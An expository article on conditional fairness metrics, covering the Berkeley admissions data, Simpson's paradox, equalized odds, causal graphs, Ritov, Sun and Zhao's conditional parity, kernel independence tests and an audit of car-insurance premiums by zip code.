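# Conditional fairness metrics and the choice of variables to condition on

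## Why a comparison between groups depends on what is held fixed

A fairness metric compares how a decision procedure treats two groups, such as men and women applying to a university or black and white borrowers applying for loans. The simplest metrics compare the whole groups, while conditional fairness metrics compare only people who match in some further respect, such as job grade, credit risk or the department they applied to. The *protected attribute* is the trait that separates the groups and on which unequal treatment is suspect. A *conditioning variable* is anything the comparison holds fixed. The measured gap can shrink, vanish or change sign depending on the conditioning variable, so disputes about whether a procedure is fair are often about which variable to condition on.

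### Berkeley, 1973

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the graduate division decided on 12,763 applications to 101 departments and programmes, admitting about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that the university admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if it had admitted both sexes at the same rate. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

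Faculty in each department make most admissions decisions, so "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" looks for the departments responsible for the campus-wide shortfall of women, but does not find them. Sixteen departments had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85 to test. Four of those admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

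They then redid the campus-wide calculation. For each department, they multiplied the number of women applicants by the department's overall admission rate, then added up the results. This gave about 1,433 expected admissions of women. The university had admitted 1,493, which was 60 more than expected, whereas the first calculation had shown 277 too few. For the four preceding years, the same method gave results ranging from 4 too few women to 25 too many, all well within the range of chance.

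After accounting for department, the original Berkeley analysis found a small surplus of women admitted, about 4%, which chance would produce only about three times in a thousand. Retellings often say instead that the gap disappeared. For example, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that admission rates within departments did not differ significantly between the sexes.

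The explanation lies in where people applied. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and in general they applied more to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", to isolate the effect:

| Department | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
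|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 150 | 50 (33%) | 450 | 150 (33%) |
| Both together | 550 | 250 (45%) | 650 | 250 (38%) |

Each department admits men and women at the same rate, but the university as a whole admits a smaller share of women. A group's overall rate is the average of the departmental rates, weighted by the share of its members who applied to each department. The overall rate for men is 73% × 1/2 + 27% × 1/3, or 45%, and for women it is 31% × 1/2 + 69% × 1/3, or 38%. The rate for women is lower only because a larger share of them applied to the department that admits fewer of its applicants.

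This gap becomes a reversal if machismatics admits 110 women instead of 100 and social warfare admits 160 instead of 150. Women then do better than men in both departments (55% against 50%, and 36% against 33%) but still do worse overall (42% against 45%). The same reversal occurred in real departments. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes data on the six largest, labeled A to F. Department A admitted 82% of its 108 women applicants and 62% of its 825 men, and department F admitted 7% of its 341 women and 6% of its 373 men. Together, these two departments admitted about 25% of women and 45% of men.

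Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, although it is consistent with the rules of probability. It can occur only if group membership is correlated with the variable that divides the population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, each department would have had the same weight in both groups' overall rates, and no reversal could occur.

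### Parity, with and without a condition

Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for the two groups. Let Ŷ ("Y-hat") be the decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ŷ can also be a prediction, such as a forecast that a borrower will repay, since a decision often follows directly from a prediction. Y is the true outcome, in this case whether the borrower repays. Z is the conditioning variable.

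*Demographic parity* compares the groups as wholes. It requires the decision to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "among those with", so the left side is the share of group 0 who get a yes. Berkeley failed this test, 44% to 35%. A lottery for places at a public secondary school passes it, apart from chance differences, and Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the lottery as a case where demographic parity is the right standard. They think it is the wrong standard for a figure from the American Civil Liberties Union, which reported that a black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They argue that rates of cannabis use might differ between the groups, and then the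 ratio alone would not prove that the police target black people. Their argument leaves open whether the police do so.

*Conditional independence* is the idea that replaces the crude comparison. The decision is independent of the protected attribute given Z if, for every combination of a and z that occurs,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z)

In the table above, men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission. This condition is written Ŷ ⊥ A | Z. Ritov and colleagues call it conditional parity and treat many other fairness criteria as instances of it.

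The equation has to hold for each value of Z separately, not just on average over departments. Bickel and colleagues show why by changing their own example. Suppose machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, while social warfare admits 200 women and no men. The shortfall of 50 women in one department cancels the surplus of 50 in the other, so the adjusted campus figure is zero. The campus totals are still 250 men and 250 women, as in the table. Both the adjusted figure and the totals are therefore the same as if the departments were even-handed, even though both are grossly biased.

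*Equalized odds* conditions on the true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as the requirement that prediction and protected attribute be independent given Y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Courts in the United States have used a tool named COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Equalized odds would require that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled the same share of each racial group high-risk, and likewise among those who did. In practice, auditors allow a small tolerance, since two measured rates are almost never identical. The news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's predictions in Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk more often than white defendants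 who did not, which is a clear failure of the first requirement (recounted in Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025).

A procedure can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity. Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another use cannabis, and that the police charge every user and nobody else. The groups' charge rates differ, which violates demographic parity, but the police charge all users and no non-users in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue for their criterion, equalized odds, partly because a perfectly accurate prediction always satisfies it. But anyone who adopts equalized odds accepts that a difference in true outcomes justifies a difference in treatment, whatever produced the difference in outcomes.

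### Causal graphs

None of these formulas distinguishes causes from effects. Much of the argument over what to hold fixed depends on that distinction, which causal graphs are usually used to represent. A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable.

The usual graph for Berkeley has three nodes: sex, department and admission. An arrow runs from sex to department because something about growing up male or female led applicants towards different fields. Another runs from department to admission because some departments admit a far larger share of their applicants than others. A third runs directly from sex to admission and represents any influence that an applicant's sex had on the committee. This direct arrow is close to what Bickel and colleagues called "discrimination",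 where an applicant's sex influences the decision despite having no bearing on their qualifications. They used "bias" to mean only a statistical association.

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Two such paths lead from sex to admission, one direct and one through department. A variable in the middle of a directed path, like department, is a *mediator*.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. People who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches because a night of drinking causes both. Among people who drank the same amount, the correlation goes away. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make unrelated variables correlate. Suppose two diseases are unrelated in the general population, and either is enough to put a person in hospital.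 Among hospital patients, the diseases correlate negatively, because a patient who lacks one is more likely to have come in with the other.

The effect of holding a variable fixed depends on its causal role. Holding a confounder fixed removes a misleading correlation, holding a collider fixed creates one, and holding a mediator fixed removes part of a real influence. A table of counts can't show which kind of variable one is dealing with, so the arrows in the causal graph have to come from knowledge of how the process works. Even specialists use these terms loosely. Baumeister and colleagues give department as an example of a "confounding" variable, but on the three-node graph it is a mediator, since sex influences the choice of department and not the other way round. The label matters because adjusting for a mediator, unlike adjusting for a confounder, excludes part of sex's effect on a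 person's chances, and the analyst should explain why that part does not count.

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = engineering) is the admission rate among people who chose engineering. P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Z = engineering)) is the rate that would result if someone assigned every applicant to engineering, whatever they would have chosen. Bhadane and colleagues formally define such an *intervention* as replacing the rule that normally generates the variable with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into that variable.

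The two rates differ when the people who choose a department differ from other applicants in some way that also affects admission. If applicants strong in mathematics favour engineering, and engineering committees favour them, the observed rate will be higher than the rate under assignment by lot. Bickel and colleagues observed which departments applicants chose but did not assign applicants to departments. Their comparison isolates the direct arrow from sex to admission if department and admission have no common cause, an assumption that critics later disputed for Berkeley.

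### The status of department

Even if that assumption holds and the direct effect of sex on admission did not harm women, it does not follow that Berkeley treated women fairly, because the path from sex to admission through department remains. *Fair Enough?* (2023) interprets the department figures as showing that there was no direct discrimination and that the whole disparity came from applicants' choices. It adds that conditional metrics suit cases where one assumes the mediator is legitimate, but the admissions figures cannot establish that department is a legitimate mediator.

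Bickel and colleagues were less reassuring than many who cite them. They wrote in their closing summary that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" toward fields that are more crowded and less well funded. This was partly because the departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter, and women had not had the same preparation in it as men. Bickel and colleagues also had to assume that men and women who applied to the same field were equally qualified, and they admitted that in its broadest sense this was false. The assumption could fail in either direction. If the few women who applied to engineering were better qualified than the men who applied, equal admission rates would be evidence of unequal treatment. They also noted that their verdict did not deal with "politically or morally defined null hypotheses".

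Loftus and colleagues argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair because of what influenced applicants' choice of department, and that deciding this requires value judgements. Socialization is a diffuse influence, and a university might fairly reply that it is not responsible for how its applicants were raised. But Hardt and Recht suggest in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that a department may have advertised its programme in a way that discouraged women from applying, or may have had a reputation for treating them badly. In either case, the department's own conduct would have affected who applied, and a comparison that holds department fixed would leave that conduct out. The counts of applicants and admissions could be exactly the same if the department had done nothing to discourage women.

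A *permitted variable* is a conditioning variable whose link with the protected attribute people accept as a legitimate reason for a disparity. The literature also calls such variables explanatory, fair, admissible or legitimate. Baumeister and colleagues, who write software that monitors a stream of decisions for unfair gaps, require the user to specify the legitimate factors in advance, from background knowledge. That is a sensible division of labour for software, but it leaves the user with the hard question of who or what decides that department may be held fixed, when the choice of department may itself reflect unequal treatment.

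## Conditional parity as defined by Ritov, Sun and Zhao

Ritov and colleagues use an example to show that a claim of discrimination involves two attributes. A woman at a consulting firm complains that her employer treats her worse than it treats men. She compares herself with men in her own position, not with every man at the firm, so she tacitly accepts that the firm may treat other positions differently, for instance by paying senior staff more. Sex is the protected attribute. Position is the permitted variable, which they call the *discriminatory attribute* because the firm may legitimately discriminate on it, in the neutral sense of telling people apart.

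Ritov, Sun and Zhao hold that a claim of pay discrimination is incomplete until someone names the attribute to condition on, because that attribute determines which two groups to compare. A woman might earn less than the men at her firm on average but exactly as much as the men in her position. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether position justifies unequal pay.

### The definition

Let X be whatever an auditor examines: a decision, a price, a score or a whole list of numbers. X satisfies conditional parity with respect to A, given Z = z, if its distribution among people with Z = z is the same in every group:

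P(X ∈ B | A = a, Z = z) = P(X ∈ B | A = a′, Z = z)

for any two groups a and a′ and any set B of possible values. If this holds for every z, X satisfies parity given Z. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula only asks for equal rates. For an insurance premium it asks for more, since two groups could pay the same on average while one of them faces a much wider spread of prices.

Ritov and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance. Let d be a distance between distributions. X satisfies ε-conditional parity given Z = z if the distance between the two most dissimilar groups is at most ε:

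max over a, a′ of d( distribution of X given a and z, distribution of X given a′ and z ) ≤ ε

With a yes-or-no decision, d can be the difference between two rates. If a department admits 50% of its men and 47% of its women, it satisfies the condition for ε = 0.03 but not for any smaller ε.

For other kinds of X, the auditor has to pick a distance. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, use the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. They measure how far each group's predicted risks lie from those of all patients with the same outcome, then add up the distances. The sum can look small even when one group out of many fares badly, while the maximum in the definition above would reveal the problem. With either measure, the auditor still has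 to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

### Older criteria as special cases

If Z is a constant, conditional parity becomes demographic parity. If X is a prediction Ŷ and Z is the true outcome Y, it becomes equalized odds. Requiring parity only at Y = 1, the outcome that earns the benefit, gives a weaker criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro called *equal opportunity*. In lending, equal opportunity means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, credit Ritov, Sun and Zhao with the term "conditional parity" and derive equalized odds from it in the same way.

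*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes more work, because it concerns what would have happened to the same person in another group. It needs a *structural equation model*, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable that says how its direct causes determine it. Background factors, which nothing in the model causes, receive their values at random. To find out what would have happened to a rejected woman had she been a man, one uses the evidence E about her to infer her likely background factors, changes her sex to male, and recomputes everything downstream. The prediction is counterfactually fair given E = e if

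P(Ŷ(A←0) = 1 | E = e) = P(Ŷ(A←1) = 1 | E = e)

where Ŷ(A←a) is the prediction after setting A to a.

Ritov and colleagues turn this into conditional parity by changing the model so that a lottery assigns A. Call the lottery's result A\* and the resulting prediction Ŷ\*. The lottery is independent of the background factors, and therefore of the evidence, so looking at people for whom the lottery came out as a is the same as setting A to a. The condition above becomes

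P(Ŷ\* = 1 | E = e, A\* = 0) = P(Ŷ\* = 1 | E = e, A\* = 1)

This is conditional parity in which the conditioning variable is the evidence observed in the real world and the prediction comes from the altered world.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao connect this criterion with *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and everything else had been the same. They point out that "everything else" cannot always stay the same. If a lesbian employee had been a man, either her sexual orientation or the sex she is attracted to would have had to change.

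### What the definition implies

Suppose a bank computes a score X that satisfies parity given Z, then approves everyone who scores above 600. The approvals satisfy parity too. To prove it for any rule f, let B be a set of possible results and f⁻¹(B) the set of scores that f turns into a result in B. Then

P(f(X) ∈ B | A = a, Z = z) = P(X ∈ f⁻¹(B) | A = a, Z = z)

The right side is the same for every group because X satisfies parity, so the left side is too. The proof assumes that f uses only X. If the bank adds ten points for men after computing the score, the final score may not satisfy parity.

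Engineers can therefore clean the inputs once, and any algorithm that uses only those inputs will also have the property. Ritov and colleagues see this strategy in work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a program can do arithmetic with meanings. In one embedding trained on news articles, "engineer" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "actor" and "actress", estimated the directions in which the pairs differ, and removed those directions from the embedding.

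The converse does not hold. A bank could approve equal shares of two groups at a cut-off score of 600 even if the groups' scores were distributed quite differently above and below it. Those differences would matter if the bank moved the cut-off or used the scores to set interest rates.

A rule that uses only Z also satisfies conditional parity given Z trivially, because two people with the same z get the same result. An insurer that sets premiums purely by zip code therefore satisfies parity given zip code, even if it charges every black neighbourhood double. Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is vacuous where zip code is a good proxy for race. Under complete segregation, each zip code contains only one group, so groups can't be compared within a zip code.

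Conditional and demographic parity do not imply each other. As the Berkeley example showed, overall admission rates can differ even when each department admits men and women at equal rates. Demographic parity can also hold without conditional parity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two departments. One admits 60 men and 40 women, and the other admits 40 men and 60 women. Each sex has an overall admission rate of 50%, but each department admits men and women at different rates. Ritov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is rare in practice. If Z is independent of A, each value of Z has the same weight in every group's overall rate, so conditional parity implies demographic parity. Conditional parity can hold without demographic parity when the permitted variable is distributed differently in the two groups, and people also argue about whether to permit the variable in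 these cases.

### Cannabis charges and disabled drivers

For the cannabis charges, Ritov and colleagues prefer equalized odds to demographic parity, with drug use as the true outcome. But nobody has a list of users, and police records mostly show drug use among people the police have stopped. If officers stop black residents more often, researchers can't tell from the records how many white users the police missed, and they need another source, such as a household survey. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms*, describe the same obstacle in lending, where a bank finds out whether people default only if it lends to them.

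Cannabis use is also only one candidate for Z. Conditioning on neighbourhood instead would remove from the comparison any effect of patrolling black neighbourhoods more heavily.

The disabled-driver example is meant to show that equalized odds can be too strict. An insurer predicts accident risk from driving records. A driver's ability affects both the record and the true risk. It also affects whether the driver is disabled, because poor drivers have more accidents and accidents cause disabilities. Ability therefore confounds disability and driving record. In this model, disability has no effect on driving, and the insurer doesn't use it in the prediction.

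In a hypothetical population, half of drivers are good and half are poor, and 10% of the good drivers and 30% of the poor ones are disabled. In the coming year, 10% of good drivers and 40% of poor drivers will have an accident, whether or not they are disabled. The insurer flags all the poor drivers, and only them, as high-risk. Among drivers who have no accident, it will have flagged 67% of the disabled and 34% of the rest, which violates equalized odds. Conditioning on the outcome does not hold ability fixed, because most poor drivers have no accident that year, and poor drivers are more common among the disabled.

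As a repair, Ritov and colleagues propose *equalized counterfactual odds*, which is equalized odds in the altered model where a lottery assigns A:

P(Ŷ\* = 1 | Y\* = y, A\* = 0) = P(Ŷ\* = 1 | Y\* = y, A\* = 1), for each y

Here Y\* is the outcome in the altered model. The lottery deletes every arrow into A, which removes any correlation that a common cause had produced. In the example, disabled and non-disabled drivers now have the same mix of abilities, and the insurer flags 40% of the accident-free drivers in each group. The remaining paths begin with an arrow out of A and are called *front-door paths*. Ritov and colleagues prove that the criterion holds if the outcome blocks every front-door path from A to the prediction.

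Whether a prediction meets the criterion depends on the graph. Suppose some disabled people have worse driving records because they drove cars not adapted for them. Then an arrow runs from disability to the driving record, the lottery does not remove it, and the same prediction can fail. The data on records, disabilities and accidents might look much the same in both cases, so whoever applies the criterion has to know why disabled drivers have worse records.

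### Hiring a priest

Another hypothetical example shows how conditional parity differs from counterfactual fairness. A church gives each applicant a score Z = A × U, where A is 1 for Christians and 0 for everyone else, and U is talent for the work, uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. It hires anyone who scores at least 1.8. The church rejects an atheist with a talent of 1.9 because he scores 0, but it would have hired him if he were Christian.

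Counterfactual fairness therefore fails. The applicants with a score of 0 are non-Christians, and the church hires none of them. Their score gives no information about their talent, so if they were Christians, the church would hire the 10% whose talent is 1.8 or more. Ritov and colleagues say that equalized counterfactual odds holds because the score blocks the only front-door path from religion to hiring, so religion makes no further difference once the score is fixed.

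That argument treats the score as the outcome to hold fixed. If the true qualification were talent alone, the criterion would fail as badly as counterfactual fairness does, because among applicants with a talent of 1.9 the church hires all the Christians and none of the atheists. Most people would accept the church's policy because they think a priest has to share the faith, which makes belief part of the qualification. Many would say belief is not part of the qualification for an accountant at the same church, although the mathematics is identical.

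Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized counterfactual odds, just as they satisfy equalized odds. They can still fail counterfactual fairness, since the protected attribute may affect the outcome itself. Ritov and colleagues count this against counterfactual fairness, which they call "fairly stringent", but someone who thinks the outcome reflects past injustice could count it in its favour.

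### Sex and sexual orientation

In April 2017, a federal appeals court in the United States decided *Hively v. Ivy Tech*, a case about whether a ban on sex discrimination in employment also covers sexual orientation. The majority held that nobody can discriminate on sexual orientation without discriminating on sex. Ritov and colleagues reply that it is possible, if the sex to which a person is attracted is the permitted variable. It helps to write out two policies:

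| Applicant | Attracted to | Employer rejects gay people | Employer rejects anyone attracted to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Women | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man | Women | Hired | Rejected |
| Woman | Men | Hired | Hired |
| Man | Men | Rejected | Hired |

Holding attraction fixed means comparing the first two rows with each other and the last two with each other. The employer in the right-hand column treats men and women alike in both comparisons, but treats lesbians worse than straight women. Ritov and colleagues count that as discrimination on sexual orientation but not on sex, so their claim is formally correct.

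But that employer also turns away straight men and welcomes gay men, which is not the conduct the case was about. An employer who rejects gay people fails both comparisons. It turns away a woman attracted to women and hires a man attracted to women, as the majority's reasoning suggests. This employer is cleared of sex discrimination only if we hold sexual orientation itself fixed and compare gay women with gay men. The example does support Ritov, Sun and Zhao's broader point that the dispute depends on an unnamed Z, although the Z they name favours the majority.

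### Testing for conditional parity

When Z has only a few values, an auditor can compare the groups at each value. When Z is continuous, as with the average insurance loss in an area, almost no two cases share the same value. A traditional solution is to predict X from Z with a straight line, do the same for A, and check whether the prediction errors correlate. This finds only linear relationships. Ritov and colleagues use a more flexible version by Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two cases are. The usual choice is exp(−distance²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n zip codes, with X the premium, A the minority share and Z the risk, the test works like this:

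1. Compute the similarity of every pair of zip codes in A, in Z, and in X and Z together. This gives three n × n tables, which the auditor centres so that each row and column averages zero.
2. Use Z to predict the patterns in the other two tables, with a flexible regression, and subtract the predictions. In matrix form, this means multiplying each table on both sides by R = ε(K + εI)⁻¹, where K is the table for Z, I is the identity matrix and ε is here a small constant that prevents overfitting.
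3. Multiply the two remaining tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n. The total is large if zip codes that resemble each other in unexplained premiums also resemble each other in unexplained minority share.
4. Compare the total with the values that would arise by chance under conditional independence. In large samples, these follow a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which the auditor can simulate. The share of simulated values above the observed one is the p-value.

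The first step combines X with Z so that the test can detect gaps that occur only at certain levels of risk. For example, an insurer might overcharge minority areas where risk is high and undercharge them where risk is low, so that the two cancel on average. With suitable kernels, the quantity that the total estimates is zero only if X and A are independent given Z.

Later work gives reasons for caution about this test. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test limits false alarms to a rate α for every continuous distribution, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most α, which is no better than rejecting at random. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of Z. They are independent given Z, but they seem strongly related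 to anyone who does not know to check that decimal place.

Such cases are contrived, but He and colleagues trace the failures that people meet in practice to imperfect regressions in step 2. If both regressions make errors at the same values of Z, the leftovers correlate even though the true quantities do not. In two of their simulated scenarios, the test wrongly rejected independence 10% and 21% of the time. Using more data for the final comparison makes this worse unless the regressions improve too, because the test's threshold shrinks until the regression error exceeds it. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, reduce the bias by fitting the regressions on separate parts of the data. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports substantially fewer false alarms than earlier methods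 on several benchmarks, but notes that exact control without assumptions remains impossible.

### The car-insurance study

Drivers in mostly minority areas of the United States often pay more for car insurance, and insurers say this is because those areas are riskier. Ritov and colleagues tested this explanation on data from ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. They used 98,441 quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Only her zip code varied. They conditioned on the average loss in the zip code, which is the amount insurers paid on liability claims divided by the number of insured cars.

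For California, they tested whether premiums were independent of the percentage of minority residents, given risk. They also tested whether premiums were independent of the state's "underserved" label, which applies to areas with many uninsured drivers, low incomes and a population at least two-thirds minority. Of the 1,648 zip codes, 145 had the label. The last column below comes from ProPublica's analysis. It gives the average premium in risky underserved areas divided by the average in other areas of similar risk, with a range for insurers that have several subsidiaries.

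| Insurer | p-value, minority percentage | p-value, "underserved" | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Berkshire Hathaway (Geico) | 0.488 | 0.456 | 1.03 |
| Farmers | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.07 |
| Liberty Mutual | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.12–1.33 |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 | 1.02 |
| Nationwide | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.10–1.14 |
| Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 | 1.05–1.07 |
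| State Farm | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.06 |
| USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.18–1.19 |

They rejected independence from minority percentage for seven of the nine insurers and from underserved status for six. In Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago, they rejected independence from minority percentage for every insurer they tested.

The kernel test responds to dependence of any shape and in either direction, so a low p-value does not mean that minority areas pay more. Allstate has the same p-values as Liberty Mutual, although its ratio is slightly below 1. The ratios better show who pays more and by how much, but they cover only the riskier areas and could miss a gap elsewhere.

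Progressive's split result comes from turning the minority percentage into a label. If premiums are independent of the percentage given risk, they are also independent of any label based on the percentage alone, but independence from the label doesn't guarantee independence from the percentage. An insurer could charge more in areas that are 40% minority than in areas that are 5% minority, and the label would put both in the same category. Ritov and colleagues tested nine cutoffs for the label and found p-values below 0.05 at 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and above 0.05 at 10%, 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. An auditor who tested only one cutoff could have reached either conclusion. The official label also depends on income and uninsured drivers, and only a third of the zip codes that are over 60% minority have it. With so few underserved areas, the test may also have had too little data to detect a moderate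 gap.

### Whose losses count as risk

The study relies on average loss being a good measure of the imaginary teacher's risk. Ritov and colleagues say they would have preferred claims data for drivers like her but could not get it. James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, disputes this assumption in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). In his example, a driver costs $200 to insure at 10,000 miles a year and $100 at 5,000. Everyone in a minority area drives the lower mileage, and everyone in another area drives the higher. An insurer that charges a high-mileage driver $200 in both areas is pricing correctly, yet her premium is twice the average loss in the minority area and equal to it in the other.

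Lynch's two areas have different average losses, so a comparison at equal average loss would not match them. His objection still applies to areas with equal average losses. Suppose residents of one area drive 5,000 miles on dangerous roads and residents of another drive 10,000 miles on roads half as dangerous. Both areas have the same average loss, but a newcomer who drives 10,000 miles costs twice as much to insure in the first. A correct premium would then violate conditional parity given average loss. Conditioning on average loss could also hide a real disparity.

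ProPublica and Consumer Reports, which investigated together, replied in a letter that Carrier Management (2017) printed in full. They wrote that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, which differed in age, gender, number of drivers and number of cars, and found consistent results. They did not mention mileage, so they only partly answered Lynch.

Average loss also pools all insurers, while each company has its own customers. California's insurance department raised this objection, and the ProPublica reporter Julia Angwin called it fair in BTPM NPR's *Are Car Insurers Making Minorities Pay Higher Premiums?* (2017). Her team could check it for one company, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses by zip code in a filing. According to ProPublica, those losses had a correlation of only 0.43 with the state's figures. When ProPublica used the company's own losses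 for one Nationwide subsidiary, the gap in risky areas rose from 14% to 21%. This is evidence against the objection, but it comes from a single insurer. The California losses were also old, from 2007 to 2011, and covered only payouts at the minimum level of coverage, whereas the teacher was buying more.

If minority areas are riskier on average and average loss measures risk imperfectly, then holding average loss fixed removes only part of the difference in risk, and the rest appears as a link between premiums and race. The study therefore shows that, for most of these insurers, average loss does not explain the whole relationship between premiums and minority share, provided that the test's false-alarm problem did not produce the result. Data to determine whether the insurers' actual risks explain that relationship are still scarce. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes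 in Michigan* (2024) likewise did not address disparate impact given insurers' past losses.

### Achieving parity by randomization

Ritov and colleagues also propose a way to correct a score that violates equalized odds. For each group, they use a table of probabilities, K₀ or K₁, whose entry K(i, j) is the chance that a person with score i receives the new score j. They choose the tables so that, among people with the same true outcome, the new scores have the same distribution in both groups. Nobody knows a person's true outcome at the time of the decision, so each group needs a single table that works for both outcomes. In general, this requires randomizing the scores of both groups, not only those of the group that does better.

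A solution always exists, because one can ignore the old scores and assign new ones at random. Wei and Niethammer note that complete randomness is fair by almost every measure but that nobody would want it. Ritov and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the tables that change scores as little as possible. They also require that a higher old score lead to a higher new score on average.

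Ritov, Sun and Zhao try their correction on a simulated test that resembles a college entrance exam. One group has higher ability on average, and the test is also biased in its favour by exactly the amount that makes a given score predict the same ability in both groups. An admissions office could therefore make the best possible use of the score by treating it identically for everyone. Yet of two applicants with equal ability, the one from the stronger group gets a higher score on average. After the correction, the Brier score, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rises from 0.190 to 0.209 in one group and from 0.182 to 0.200 in the other. Reducing the original predictions to two categories, without the correction, already raises it to 0.206 and 0.199, so the correction itself adds little error here.

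For insurance, they apply the idea to the property-damage premiums of one company, Garrison. They assume that it insures the same number of cars in every zip code, which they admit is unrealistic. After adjusting for risk, white customers pay on average $1.54 less than predicted and minority customers pay $1.65 more. Since the company does not know its customers' race, they suggest shifting costs between zip codes according to racial composition and adding a random component to premiums, for instance by letting the price depend slightly on a nearly irrelevant detail. Both groups then have an average deviation of zero and the same spread of $29.80, up from $25.70 for white customers and $29.20 for minority customers. Shifting costs is enough to remove the gap in average prices. The added noise only makes the two distributions match, and it is hard to see whom this helps.

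### No rule for choosing Z

Ritov and colleagues' main lesson for practitioners is that they must name the permitted variable, but they give no rule for choosing it. They warn that some choices, such as zip code, defeat the purpose, but they don't say how strongly a variable may correlate with race before it becomes a proxy. Banning all variables that correlate with race would not work, because it could rule out average loss and would make conditional parity imply demographic parity.

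Users of the definition have relied on judgement to choose the conditioning variables. Zhou and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, recommend measuring fairness given "some appropriate variables". For lending they suggest legitimate credit characteristics such as the FICO score, a credit rating widely used in the United States, and call this reasonable. A borrower who thinks credit scores carry over the effects of past discrimination would disagree, and neither side could use the definition to support its position.

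Dwork and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2012 with *individual fairness*, which requires a procedure to treat similar people similarly and so needs a measure of similarity. They suggested that a regulator set the measure or that civil rights organizations propose one, and that it stay open to discussion and revision. Ritov and colleagues mention this suggestion but do not propose a similar process for choosing Z.

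## Other statistical criteria with a permitted variable

Ritov, Sun and Zhao's definition applies separately at each value of Z. An auditor who finds a ten-point gap in one department and none in another often wants a single figure for the whole university, and researchers have proposed several. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) splits a gap into a part that the permitted variable explains and a part that it doesn't. Corbett-Davies and colleagues introduced *conditional statistical parity* in 2017, in work on pretrial detention. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) proposed *conditional fairness*, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed *conditional demographic disparity*. All four make comparisons within a *stratum*, a set of people who share a value of the permitted variable.

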